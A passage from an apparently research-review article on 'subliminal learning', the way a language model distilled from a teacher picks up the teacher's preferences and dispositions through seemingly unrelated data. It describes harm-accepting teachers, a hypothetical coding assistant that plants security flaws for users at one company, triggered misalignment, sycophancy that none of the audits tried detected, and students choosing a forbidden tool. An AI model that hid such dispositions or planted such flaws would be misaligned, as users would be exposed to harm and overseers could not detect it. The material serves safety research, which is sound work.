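Amir Zur and colleagues proposed an earlier explanation based on the last stage of the network. A model computes the logit of a token $v$ as $u_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is its final vector of activations and $u_v$ is the token's row in the output matrix. A model can raise the logit of "owl" by moving $h$ in the direction of $u_{\text{owl}}$, but this also raises the logit of every token whose row points partly in the same direction. Zur and colleagues call these tokens entangled. In their explanation, a teacher with a preference for owls writes the numbers entangled with "owl" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write those numbers also raises the logit of "owl".

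Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loves the number 23 raised its probability of naming cats as its favorite animal from 1% to 90%. An animal's entangled numbers were also more common in the lists from that animal's teacher. Keeping the teacher from sampling unlikely tokens reduced the success rate of subliminal learning from 60% to about 28%, so those tokens explain only part of the effect.

The evidence from prompts is indirect, because it involves a number at one position and an animal at a later one, whereas the theory is about two tokens competing at the same position. It is also unclear why unrelated tokens should overlap much. The rows for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens cannot all be perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but random rows would have a typical cosine of only about 0.016, so any large overlap must come from training.

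Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested the entanglement theory directly by removing the entangled tokens from the training data, and the students acquired the preference anyway. Entanglement also does not obviously explain why the student of the cat teacher never names cats as its least favorite animal. If training had merely made the word "cat" more likely, it should appear in that answer too.

If the theory is correct, the teacher's number frequencies should carry much of the preference even when the numbers are in random order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested this with random lists whose number frequencies came from the first number in each of a teacher's lists. These random lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

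Transfer depends on which numbers are frequent as well as on how uneven the frequencies are. When the researchers gave the same frequencies to different numbers of the same length, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. Adding numbers from the original model also weakened the effect. One number drawn from the teacher's frequencies produced more transfer alone than when it was followed by nine from the original model.

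The Pythia range probably overstates what the frequencies contribute. The Pythia teachers had written little more than one number per list, while the artificial lists had about ten, so the students saw many more draws from the same frequencies. For dogs in the fully trained Pythia-160M, artificial lists of ten kept 62% of the transfer, compared with 29% for lists of one. With twelve other teachers, whose own lists averaged between 1.5 and 5 numbers, the artificial lists kept only 11%. Frequencies therefore seem to matter most when a list contains little else. This fits the experiments in larger models, where shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

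Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a sparse set of positions in the text, rather than to particular tokens, and to the early layers of the network. At these positions are divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. For example, after a certain run of numbers, an owl-loving teacher might slightly prefer 087 to 412, and a cat-loving teacher the reverse.

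With greedy decoding, two teachers given the same prompt write identical text until they reach a divergence token, where their most likely next tokens differ. Greedy text can therefore distinguish the teachers only at divergence tokens. Sampled text can also carry evidence at other positions, but most commas and spaces provide almost no evidence because both teachers give the same token a probability close to 1.

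Blank and colleagues point out that this locates the signal but does not explain how it changes the student. If a student learns to write 087 instead of 412, something must still link that choice to owls, and a steering vector could be that link.

### Choosing data instead of generating it

If a student only needs many weak nudges in one direction, a developer should be able to find them in text that no biased teacher wrote. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, do this with a method called Logit-Linear Selection. It rests on the hypothesis that the log-probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, under a system prompt $s$, is approximately an inner product of two vectors:

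$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ represents the system prompt and $\psi(p, r)$ represents the training example. Each has roughly 10,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible texts.

A system prompt about loving owls then corresponds to a direction, $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty system prompt. How far an example points in that direction is easy to calculate from the model's own probabilities:

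$$\log P(r \mid p, s) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

Syla and Li (2026) use this to explain the owl experiment in lecture notes that share the paper's title, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They assume that fine-tuning leaves the example vectors nearly fixed and moves $\phi(\varnothing)$ in the direction of their sum. An owl teacher's lists tend to have positive scores because it wrote them under the owl prompt. The average score of its unfiltered text equals the KL divergence between the distributions with and without the prompt, so that average cannot be negative.

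Weak correlations add up across examples, as weak evidence does across positions in a text. Suppose each example contributes 0.02 on average in the owl direction, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. After 100 examples, the total owl signal is 2 and the standard deviation of the total noise is 10. After 10,000 examples, the signal is 200 and the noise is only 100, because much of the noise cancels.

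Aden-Ali and colleagues apply the score to ordinary preference data. They subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's, keep the pairs with the largest differences, and train a student on them without a system prompt. They made students favor a certain animal, take on the persona of an evil ruler, or answer in Spanish even though the training data contained no Spanish. They expect the method to work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data, because the examples there are less varied and all encourage some other behavior as well.

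The selected pairs also worked on students from other model families. Syla and Li explain this in their notes by assuming that different models have approximately the same $\psi$. But number lists would then also have the same effect on different models, and they mostly don't. The evidence from numbers better fits the idea that a vector's side effects are specific to each model. The assumption of a shared $\psi$ may still hold for meaningful sentences, because different models learn them from similar text.

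In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used neither meaningful data nor a teacher. They generated almost 20,000 lists of uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999 and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on them. They then used gradients to estimate whether training on each number would push this student toward naming elephants or away from it. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists, but left out of the loss the 27% of numbers whose estimated effect was least favorable to naming elephants.

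The new student named elephants as its favorite animal in 80% of answers, compared with 17% for the original model. When the numbers that were best for elephants were left out instead, the rate fell to about zero, and leaving out random numbers made almost no difference. The same procedure raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54%, but rarely chosen animals such as snakes reached only 6% to 8%.

No teacher had put a preference into these lists, so the preference must come from how the chosen numbers interact with the model. Long and Paulo found that the most useful numbers differed between models, and even between versions of the same model trained with a different seed or data order. The influence was spread across many numbers rather than limited to a few special tokens. When they ranked all the numbers and left out one tenth at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% along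 the ranking. This is compatible with the finding about divergence tokens, because random lists have no teacher whose predictions could diverge.

The study also shows why a result about one training step is a limited guide to a whole training run. Long and Paulo calculated the influences using a student that had already trained on the random lists. When they used the original model instead, leaving out the worst numbers raised the elephant rate only to 25–28%. They call the work preliminary and do not know why the method works.

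### One mechanism or several

Most of these accounts are compatible unless one is treated as the complete explanation. A prompt that acts like a steering vector will change number frequencies, as well as the most likely token wherever two candidates are nearly tied. When a student's weights move toward a teacher prompted this way, the change will appear as a new direction in the student's activations. The log-linear account describes the same accumulation of small effects at the level of whole examples.

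Dubiński and colleagues show that a single steering vector is not enough for some skills. For both their random network and their letter-counting task, they trained a vector directly on the correct answers. This should give the vector an advantage over the student, which never saw the task.

| Test | Best steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, ordinary inputs (R-squared) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
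| Random network, every input raised by 0.5 (R-squared) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Random network, inputs written as words (R-squared) | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counting, counts from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, counts from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

On the random network, the vector did as well as the student on inputs like those in training but much worse on unfamiliar ones. On letter counting, it did worse than the student throughout. System prompts did not reproduce the skills either. The best one raised the letter-counting score only from 27.3% to 29.8%.

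These results do not rule out a small set of vectors as the explanation. Dubiński and colleagues added their vectors at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, and a vector trained on the task could have overfitted to familiar inputs. They conclude that steering vectors may explain some subliminal learning but not all of it. A prompt can induce a preference for cats, so one direction may be enough to produce it. Learning to count letters better probably requires more than one change in the student. The letter-counting student trained on sampled text, so this kind of transfer does not require the teacher's probabilities.

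Madl argues that the mechanism depends on the trait and the experiment. To test this, Madl removed possible carriers one at a time. In the digit classifier, the signal passed through the hidden layers. In the language model experiments, students learned from teachers that favored a particular name, such as a company's, but the training loss excluded that name. The student's probability for the name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its original value. This increase almost vanished when Madl edited the output matrix so that the name's row no longer overlapped with its neighbors. Equally large random edits had no such effect.

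This is good evidence for entanglement in a setting where the neighbors' probabilities can carry the preference. Entanglement still does not explain the results with number lists, where students learned without the entangled tokens. Together, these results suggest that the choice between text and probabilities affects how a trait passes as well as how much of it does.

Madl also tested a more complex disposition, sycophancy, by training students on a teacher that tended to agree with false statements. Madl left the words that signal agreement or correction out of the loss, but the students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency. This time the signal passed mainly through the hidden layers, as in the digit classifier, but coverage was no longer a reliable warning. Removing neighboring tokens, which had stopped the leak of names, did not prevent this transfer, and none of the four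 audits Madl tried detected the sycophancy.

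## Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits through number lists when the teacher and student had different base models, and their theorem covers only students that start from the teacher's initial weights. Researchers therefore often say hidden transfer requires a shared base model. If that were right, a company could train its model on text from a competitor's model with a different base without picking up that model's hidden preferences.

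How much of a trait passes to a student with a different base model depends on what in the teacher's text carries it. The text may contain patterns specific to the teacher's weights. For example, a teacher that likes owls may produce slightly more of certain numbers, which only a near copy of the teacher associates with owls. The student should learn little from such patterns. It should learn much more from any faint meaning in the text, such as a cautious turn of phrase, which filters and human readers miss but any model that knows the language can learn from.

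### Number lists

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tests this with small models that differ in one respect at a time. Variants of Pythia-160M can differ in their initial weights (the random numbers a network has before pretraining) or in the order of their pretraining data. The public variants meant to differ only in initial weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers pretrained two of their own. The Pythia teachers preferred dogs, cats, lions or pigs, and their students trained on number lists. The gains in the table are the percentage points by which a student's probability for its teacher's animal exceeds that of a control student trained at the same settings.

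| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain of those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo-1B: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initial weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
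| Different initial weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians include only students that passed a demanding test. For each pair of base models and each animal, the researchers trained control students at 30 to 56 different settings and recorded the highest probability that any of them gave to the animal. A student passed only if it exceeded that probability. This is a good way to find out whether any transfer occurs. Of the 26,879 Pythia students whose initial weights and data order both differed from the teacher's, 5,010 passed, while chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586 passes. So hidden transfer through numbers does not strictly require a shared base model.

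The selected medians are a poor guide to how much a typical student acquires, and they understate the advantage of a shared base model. With a shared model, almost every student passes, so the selection hardly matters. When initial weights and data order both differ, 81% of students fail, and the typical student does not beat the controls. The 0.8 points are the median of only the most successful fifth.

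It also mixes the animals in different proportions. Dogs, the animal with the largest gains, accounted for more than half of the runs with shared initial weights and a different data order, but a quarter of the runs where both differed. For dogs alone, the four Pythia medians are 49.0, 10.4, 3.3 and 5.6 points. The last median is higher than the third, but stricter selection can raise a median, and only 14% of students in the last group passed the test, compared with 28% in the third, which shared the teacher's data order. With failed runs included, these two groups did not differ significantly for dogs.

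Across all runs, students with the teacher's own base model gained about 34 points more on average than students that shared neither initial weights nor data order with it. Sharing only the initial weights added about 2 points, or 7 for dogs. In OLMo, students with the teacher's base model gained 8 to 9 points more than the others, and sharing initial weights gave no measurable advantage.

The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Training barely damaged the OLMo students' language ability, so their small gains are probably a better guide to what happens in practice. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found, in larger models, that number lists can pass a trait to a different base model, but only weakly.

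A shared base model does not always give the strongest transfer. The Pythia experiments used each of 13 checkpoints (saved stages of one model's pretraining) as both teacher and student. Teachers made from Pythia-160M after 85,000 steps passed on a stronger preference to later checkpoints than to the 85,000-step checkpoint itself. In such grids of teacher-student pairs, a formula that multiplies one number for the teacher by another for the student, with a correction for how close the two were in pretraining, explained 95% to 98% of the variation. A developer who finds that a teacher's text has no effect on a copy of the teacher therefore cannot assume that the text is harmless to other models.

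When students learned from probabilities instead of number lists, the advantage of a shared base model disappeared. Every Pythia-160M student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than its control did, whether or not student and teacher had the same initial weights or data order. A preference for bears also passed between models of different sizes or families in 26 of 30 pairs. These students could learn the preference directly from the probabilities of animal names, since a high probability for "bear" has the same meaning in any model with that word in its vocabulary. Removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all of the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

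### Science answers from a harm-accepting teacher

Tests of animal preferences in very small models differ greatly from commercial distillation. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) tested a more serious disposition with more realistic data. Tang and Yen trained students on correct answers to science questions, then measured how willing the students were to risk harming people.

The researchers made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, using 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one scenario, a planned change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. During training, the researchers pushed each teacher's activations toward the opposite ending, so it had to learn to choose its own ending anyway.

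The test was ManagerBench, in which a model acting as an organization's agent must choose between meeting its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. They scored about the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

All three models and a control version trained on neutral matters, such as units of measurement, then answered the same science and technology questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version had answered it correctly at least once, which left 6,943 of 16,364. Each student trained on one correct answer per question from a single teacher. The table shows how often the students avoided harm.

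| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 |

The two teachers were 31.4 points apart, so the students reproduced 88%, 75% and 48% of the difference. The first two figures are somewhat high. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with two other random seeds, the gap was 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over all three seeds are 23.2 and 19.6 points, or 74% and 62% of the teachers' difference. Askin and colleagues found a similar figure, 66%, when they passed only text to students that shared the teacher's base model.

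Training on the original teacher's answers raised students' harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points. Students trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers missed most or all of that gain. None became clearly worse than before training, and Granite and Ministral ended slightly above where they started. A developer who compared a student only with the same model before training might therefore see an improvement and miss the teacher's influence.

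Some of the gap may also come from general caution. In scenarios where only property was at risk, Qwen2.5-7B chose the practical option 95.3% of the time after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and 85.4% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. This difference is much smaller than the one in harm avoidance, so general caution is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and the effect was much weaker, with a gap of 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral-8B and 0.3 for Granite. These teachers were 26.8 points apart, so a weaker contrast between them explains little of the drop. Whether the teacher and student come from the same company doesn't explain it either, since Ministral-8B shares a developer with these teachers and still had a smaller gap than Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and Yen did not isolate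 the cause.

The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers', but the teachers themselves barely differed. The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions of Qwen3-32B complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of the requests in one test, and 30.7% and 31.4% in another. The result shows that a disposition can pass to a student without changing its refusals, but it is little evidence of whether a teacher's refusals would also pass.

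The disposition also passed through on-policy training. Granite divides text into tokens differently from Qwen3, so the researchers compared the two models' probabilities for the shortest stretches of text that began and ended at a token boundary in both. Averaged over three seeds, the gap between students of the two teachers was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite.

These gaps are less than half as large as those from text, whereas Askin and colleagues found that on-policy training transmitted more than text did. Tang and Yen used a learning rate one tenth as high for on-policy training as for text and did not tune it, so we cannot tell from their experiment which channel transmits more.

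### Masking, rewriting and later training

Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens to find what carried the disposition. These tokens made up about 2% of the answers. Most were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting, and none of the 40 most common for each teacher related to harm or safety.

At divergence positions, "spread" and "round" were much more common in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and "hold" and "alone" in the harm-avoiding teacher's. All four words also occur in the scenario endings that the teachers learned from, so the teachers seem to have carried some of this vocabulary into their science answers, where it looked innocuous.

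The researchers then left the divergence tokens out of the loss and trained new students. For Granite, the gap fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points, compared with 26.1 when they left out the same number of other tokens at random. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 27.7 to 19.6, compared with 27.1 in the control. Accuracy on science questions hardly changed. The Granite result is more convincing, because the unmasked gap for Qwen2.5-7B had varied between 18.7 and 27.7 points across seeds. In both models, a substantial part of the disposition passed through the other 98% of positions. Simon Schrodi and colleagues had found that the same intervention largely suppressed transfer through number lists.

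Students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting teacher even when they were trained on paraphrases of the teachers' answers. Each of the three student models, before any training, paraphrased the answers from all three versions of Qwen3-32B, and the researchers trained every student on every rewritten set. The gap appeared in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. With Granite as the student, it was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, 14.7 when Ministral did and 7.3 when Granite did.

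The paraphrasing may have been too light to be a strong test. After Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the answers, more than 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the text. Between 63% and 66% were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words.

A rewriter can also add a disposition of its own. The original teacher's answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by 10.3 points, but Ministral's rewrites of them lowered it by 14.5. This may be because Ministral started with the lowest harm avoidance of the three students. Granite's rewrites fit this explanation less well, because they raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance above Granite's own level.

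Tang and Yen next tried to repair students after distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 answers from a safety dataset made them less safe. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students tested, and the students complied with at least 60% of harmful requests in one test. Direct preference optimization on 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers to the same requests worked much better.

| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before preference training | After preference training |
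|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

Preference training more than offset the disposition Granite inherited from the harm-accepting teacher. That student ended well above the original teacher's Granite student that had no preference training. The Qwen2.5-7B student did not rise as far. Preference training shrank the difference between the two teachers' students from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Preference pairs written about tradeoffs between people's safety and operational goals left similar differences of 7.6 points for Granite and 15.0 for Qwen2.5-7B.

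Diluting the data before training also helped. With half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers replaced by the original teacher's, Qwen2.5-7B no longer differed significantly from a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. For Granite, three quarters of the answers had to be replaced.

The disposition also appeared, though less clearly, in a test of tool use where an agent repeatedly fails at a task with an approved tool and can switch to a forbidden one. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, Qwen2.5-7B used it in 11.4% of scenarios after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in 4.4% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. Most of that difference arose because the harm-accepting teacher's student was more than twice as likely to call any tool. For Granite the figures were 74.6% and 67.9%, but this difference almost disappears in most versions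 of the test if unfinished scenarios count as failures instead of successes.

### Model-specific traces or faint meaning

The evidence for model-specific traces is strongest for number lists, where changing the base model removes most of the effect. Blank and colleagues also tested for such traces without training any students. They extracted steering vectors for ten traits from different models and measured whether each vector helped a model predict text written under the corresponding trait. A model's own vector reliably improved its predictions of its own text, but was less reliable for text by a different model with the same trait. This would be expected if a vector's side effects on unrelated text are partly specific to each model.

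The weak transfer between unrelated models may come from number associations they share because they learn from much of the same text. For example, any model trained on text about *101 Dalmatians* might weakly associate the number 101 with dogs. Such associations would give the numbers a faint meaning, but the Pythia experiments do not test for them.

Preferences pass between model families much more easily through ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love something, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary instructions concisely. They removed answers that revealed the preference and trained students from several families on the rest. Nearly all the students picked up the preference, and the effect was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, such as requests for a story.

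Answers to open-ended instructions can carry more meaning. One answer that passed the first filters listed things people forget for a party, including "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. According to Feng and colleagues, a follow-up investigation found that people and judge models can often identify the preference from the filtered answers. Two later analyses attribute the transfer between models to this leftover meaning, and Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation.

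There is some disagreement over whether to call transfer between different base models subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of such results, used that name. A commenter on it prefers "subtle generalization" and would reserve the older term for traits that do not cross between models. Subliminal learning would then require a shared base model by definition, and the cross-model experiments would only show how often a given dataset also contains faint meaning.

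Faint meaning in the text and model-specific traces may affect the student in much the same way, through many small changes to its weights that add up. The changes from faint meaning move almost any model toward the trait, while those from model-specific traces do so only in models very similar to the teacher.

Paraphrasing helps separate the two because it limits what the teacher can add to the meaning. In one experiment, a misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct paraphrased answers from the Alpaca dataset. A judge model scored the paraphrases for alignment, and the researchers removed those below 78 out of 100. After training on the rest, students made from the same base model gave misaligned answers to 5.5% of test questions, compared with 0.3% before training. Teachers with a preference for a certain animal also passed it on, through both Alpaca and a set of math problems.

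The researchers then chose the 10,000 paraphrases with the most divergence tokens from a pool of about 50,000. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, but with 900 answers per student, the increase could be due to chance.

These paraphrases were not always faithful. Before filtering, the misaligned teacher had changed advice on staying healthy to recommend eating high-calorie foods and sleeping less. The average alignment score after filtering was only about 80, so many of the remaining answers must have been close to the cutoff. Some of the effect may therefore have come from faint traces of misaligned meaning in the text, even when the teacher and student shared a base model.

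The effect was minimal when teacher and student came from different families. A Llama student became somewhat more misaligned after training on paraphrases by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but a Qwen student did not pick up misalignment from Llama's paraphrases. The researchers suspect that paraphrases reveal less of the teacher's dispositions than free-form answers would, because they have to preserve the original content.

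The paraphrases in Gisler and colleagues' experiment were more tightly controlled. The researchers looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used more often than a neutral one. A typical candidate was "wave", which appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's 10,000 paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's. The uses they checked fitted the original sentence, which suggests that any traces of the preference were in the wording rather than the meaning. But Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, so it is unknown whether another base model would have learned anything from the same sentences.

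The science answers are harder to classify. Students from three developers acquired the disposition from Qwen3-32B's text, so traces that only a near copy of the teacher could use cannot explain the transfer. Faint meaning fits better, and the words that the teachers carried over from their training scenarios are a plausible example. However, no experiment has yet shown how training on a slightly unusual use of "hold" in a physics solution affects a student's decision about injured pedestrians. Faint meaning also does not explain by itself why Granite learned so much from Qwen3-32B and almost nothing from Mistral-Small.

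## Dispositions that the sampled outputs do not show

Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher left traces of its disposition in its science answers. A more worrying teacher would behave like a harmless model on every distillation prompt and misbehave only in situations those prompts don't cover.

### Two teachers with the same outputs

Imagine two coding assistants. One always writes sound code. The other does too, except that it plants a security flaw whenever the user works for a certain company. A developer distills one of them with prompts that never mention the company. The argument that the student cannot inherit the difference has three premises:

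1. The student's training depends on the teacher only through its outputs in the training contexts, whether these are sampled tokens, probabilities or scores for the student's own text.
2. In all of those contexts, the two teachers give every token the same probability.
3. The prompts, the student's starting weights and all other training choices are the same for both teachers.

Both teachers therefore produce the same student, apart from random variation in sampling. The student may still plant flaws for that company, but only because of its starting weights or the way it generalizes, and it would do the same after learning from the honest teacher. Training on full probabilities instead of sampled text would not pass on the disposition either. In the terms of Cloud and colleagues' theorem, $Jd$ is zero on every training input, so nothing in training moves the student toward the bad teacher.

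Real teachers never match this exactly. Training one assistant to plant flaws changed weights it also uses for ordinary prompts, so its output probabilities on those prompts have probably shifted a little too.

For sampled text, there is a limit to how much a tiny shift can matter. Suppose the KL divergence between the two teachers averages $\varepsilon$ nats per token, and the student trains on $N$ freshly sampled tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the probability of any outcome of training, such as a student that plants flaws, differs between the two teachers by at most

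$$\sqrt{N\varepsilon/2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, a million tokens can change that probability by at most 7 percentage points. With a billion tokens, the formula gives a limit above 100 points, which rules nothing out. The cat-loving system prompt shifted Qwen's number lists by 0.141 nats per token, about 14 million times this $\varepsilon$. Soft labels have no such limit, because they show the exact size of every shift.

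Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that more data makes faint traits easier to find in a student, using filtered data on unrelated subjects. When students trained on 1,000 examples, their preference for the teacher's favorite animal increased more than their preference for any alternative for only 2 of 16 animals. With 40,000 examples, it did so for 14 of the 16.

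The effect also appeared for a harmful trait. After training on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt, students gave unsafe answers to 10.7%, 23.0% and 33.7% of test prompts, compared with 2.0% for the control. A developer who tests a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that the full dataset transmits. However, the teacher wrote every example under that system prompt, so its outputs probably differed from an ordinary model's far more than those of a teacher that rarely misbehaves.

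### Copying a model that suppresses a skill

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came close to running the thought experiment. They pretrained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages until the KL divergence was close to zero. They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to match the oracle in the same way.

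Both students now behaved almost exactly like a model that had never seen Korean. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights.

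In practice nobody has an oracle, so developers use unlearning, which trains a model to suppress a capability. One of the three methods Lee and colleagues tested pushes the model's predictions on the unwanted subject toward uniform guessing. It cut a model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. A little further training restores a capability suppressed this way.

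The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized copy of the same architecture. These students relearned the capability much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as an oracle, a model trained without the unwanted data. The test was severe, allowing 500 steps of retraining on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. It tried ten learning rates and counted the attacker's best result. One coauthor said in an online discussion of the work that even the arithmetic oracle reached 50% under this attack. A capability that is slow to relearn may therefore still be recoverable.

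A fresh start is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights it replaces. The more of the old weights the noise replaced, the harder the capability was to relearn and the longer the repair took. At the strongest setting, the student matched the model trained on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. About 30% of the compute was enough for half of the robustness.

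The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model, when the knowledge to be removed related to biological and cyber weapons. The students resisted relearning better than the unlearned models, but they lost about 5 points on a general knowledge test, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as Gemma's pretraining used.

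These experiments are good evidence that a student may not acquire a well-suppressed capability even when it is trained on the teacher's full probabilities. They are weaker evidence about hidden dispositions, because the distillation data included Korean text and multiplication problems, which showed the students how their teachers behaved in the situations that mattered. A developer who doesn't know about a hidden disposition would not know which situations to include. A student that starts from pretrained weights may also already be able to misbehave, in which case the teacher would only have to pass on the inclination.

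Suppression also has to be thorough. One arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems after unlearning, and its student relearned faster than the other students.

Filtering the unwanted subject out of the distillation data does not replace suppressing it in the teacher, because the teacher's probabilities can still reveal what the filter removed. In preliminary tests that one author described in the same discussion, filtering alone failed for simple children's stories, where wanted and unwanted text had similar contexts, but worked better for English and Korean.

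### Style without ability

In an earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT and similar data. The students learned little of what ChatGPT could do, although crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

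The students mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same question agreed only slightly more often, at 83%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15 points after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The same model reached 27 when it trained instead on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test.

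The students also became less toxic, because they learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. Every answer shows the teacher's style, and the data apparently contained enough refusals for the students to learn from, but a fact appears only if someone asks about it.

Later results contradict the paper's pessimism about ability. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers could by 2025 cheaply reproduce most or all of a stronger model's performance by training a weaker one on its outputs. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, improved the math performance of Llama-3.3-70B by training it on about 6,400 olympiad solutions from a stronger Qwen model, mixed with ordinary chat answers. The student reached 77% on held-out problems that its teacher could solve.

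Both successes, in factual questions and in math, came from training on prompts that required the ability. If rarely shown dispositions pass to students in the same way, the text would have to include the situations that trigger them.

### A teacher that rarely misbehaves

It is easy to train a model whose bad behavior is almost invisible on standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

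In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

The researchers did not distill these models. Other experiments, such as the one with the French backdoor, show that a student can acquire a conditional behavior along with its trigger, but only partially, and the results depend heavily on the training setup.

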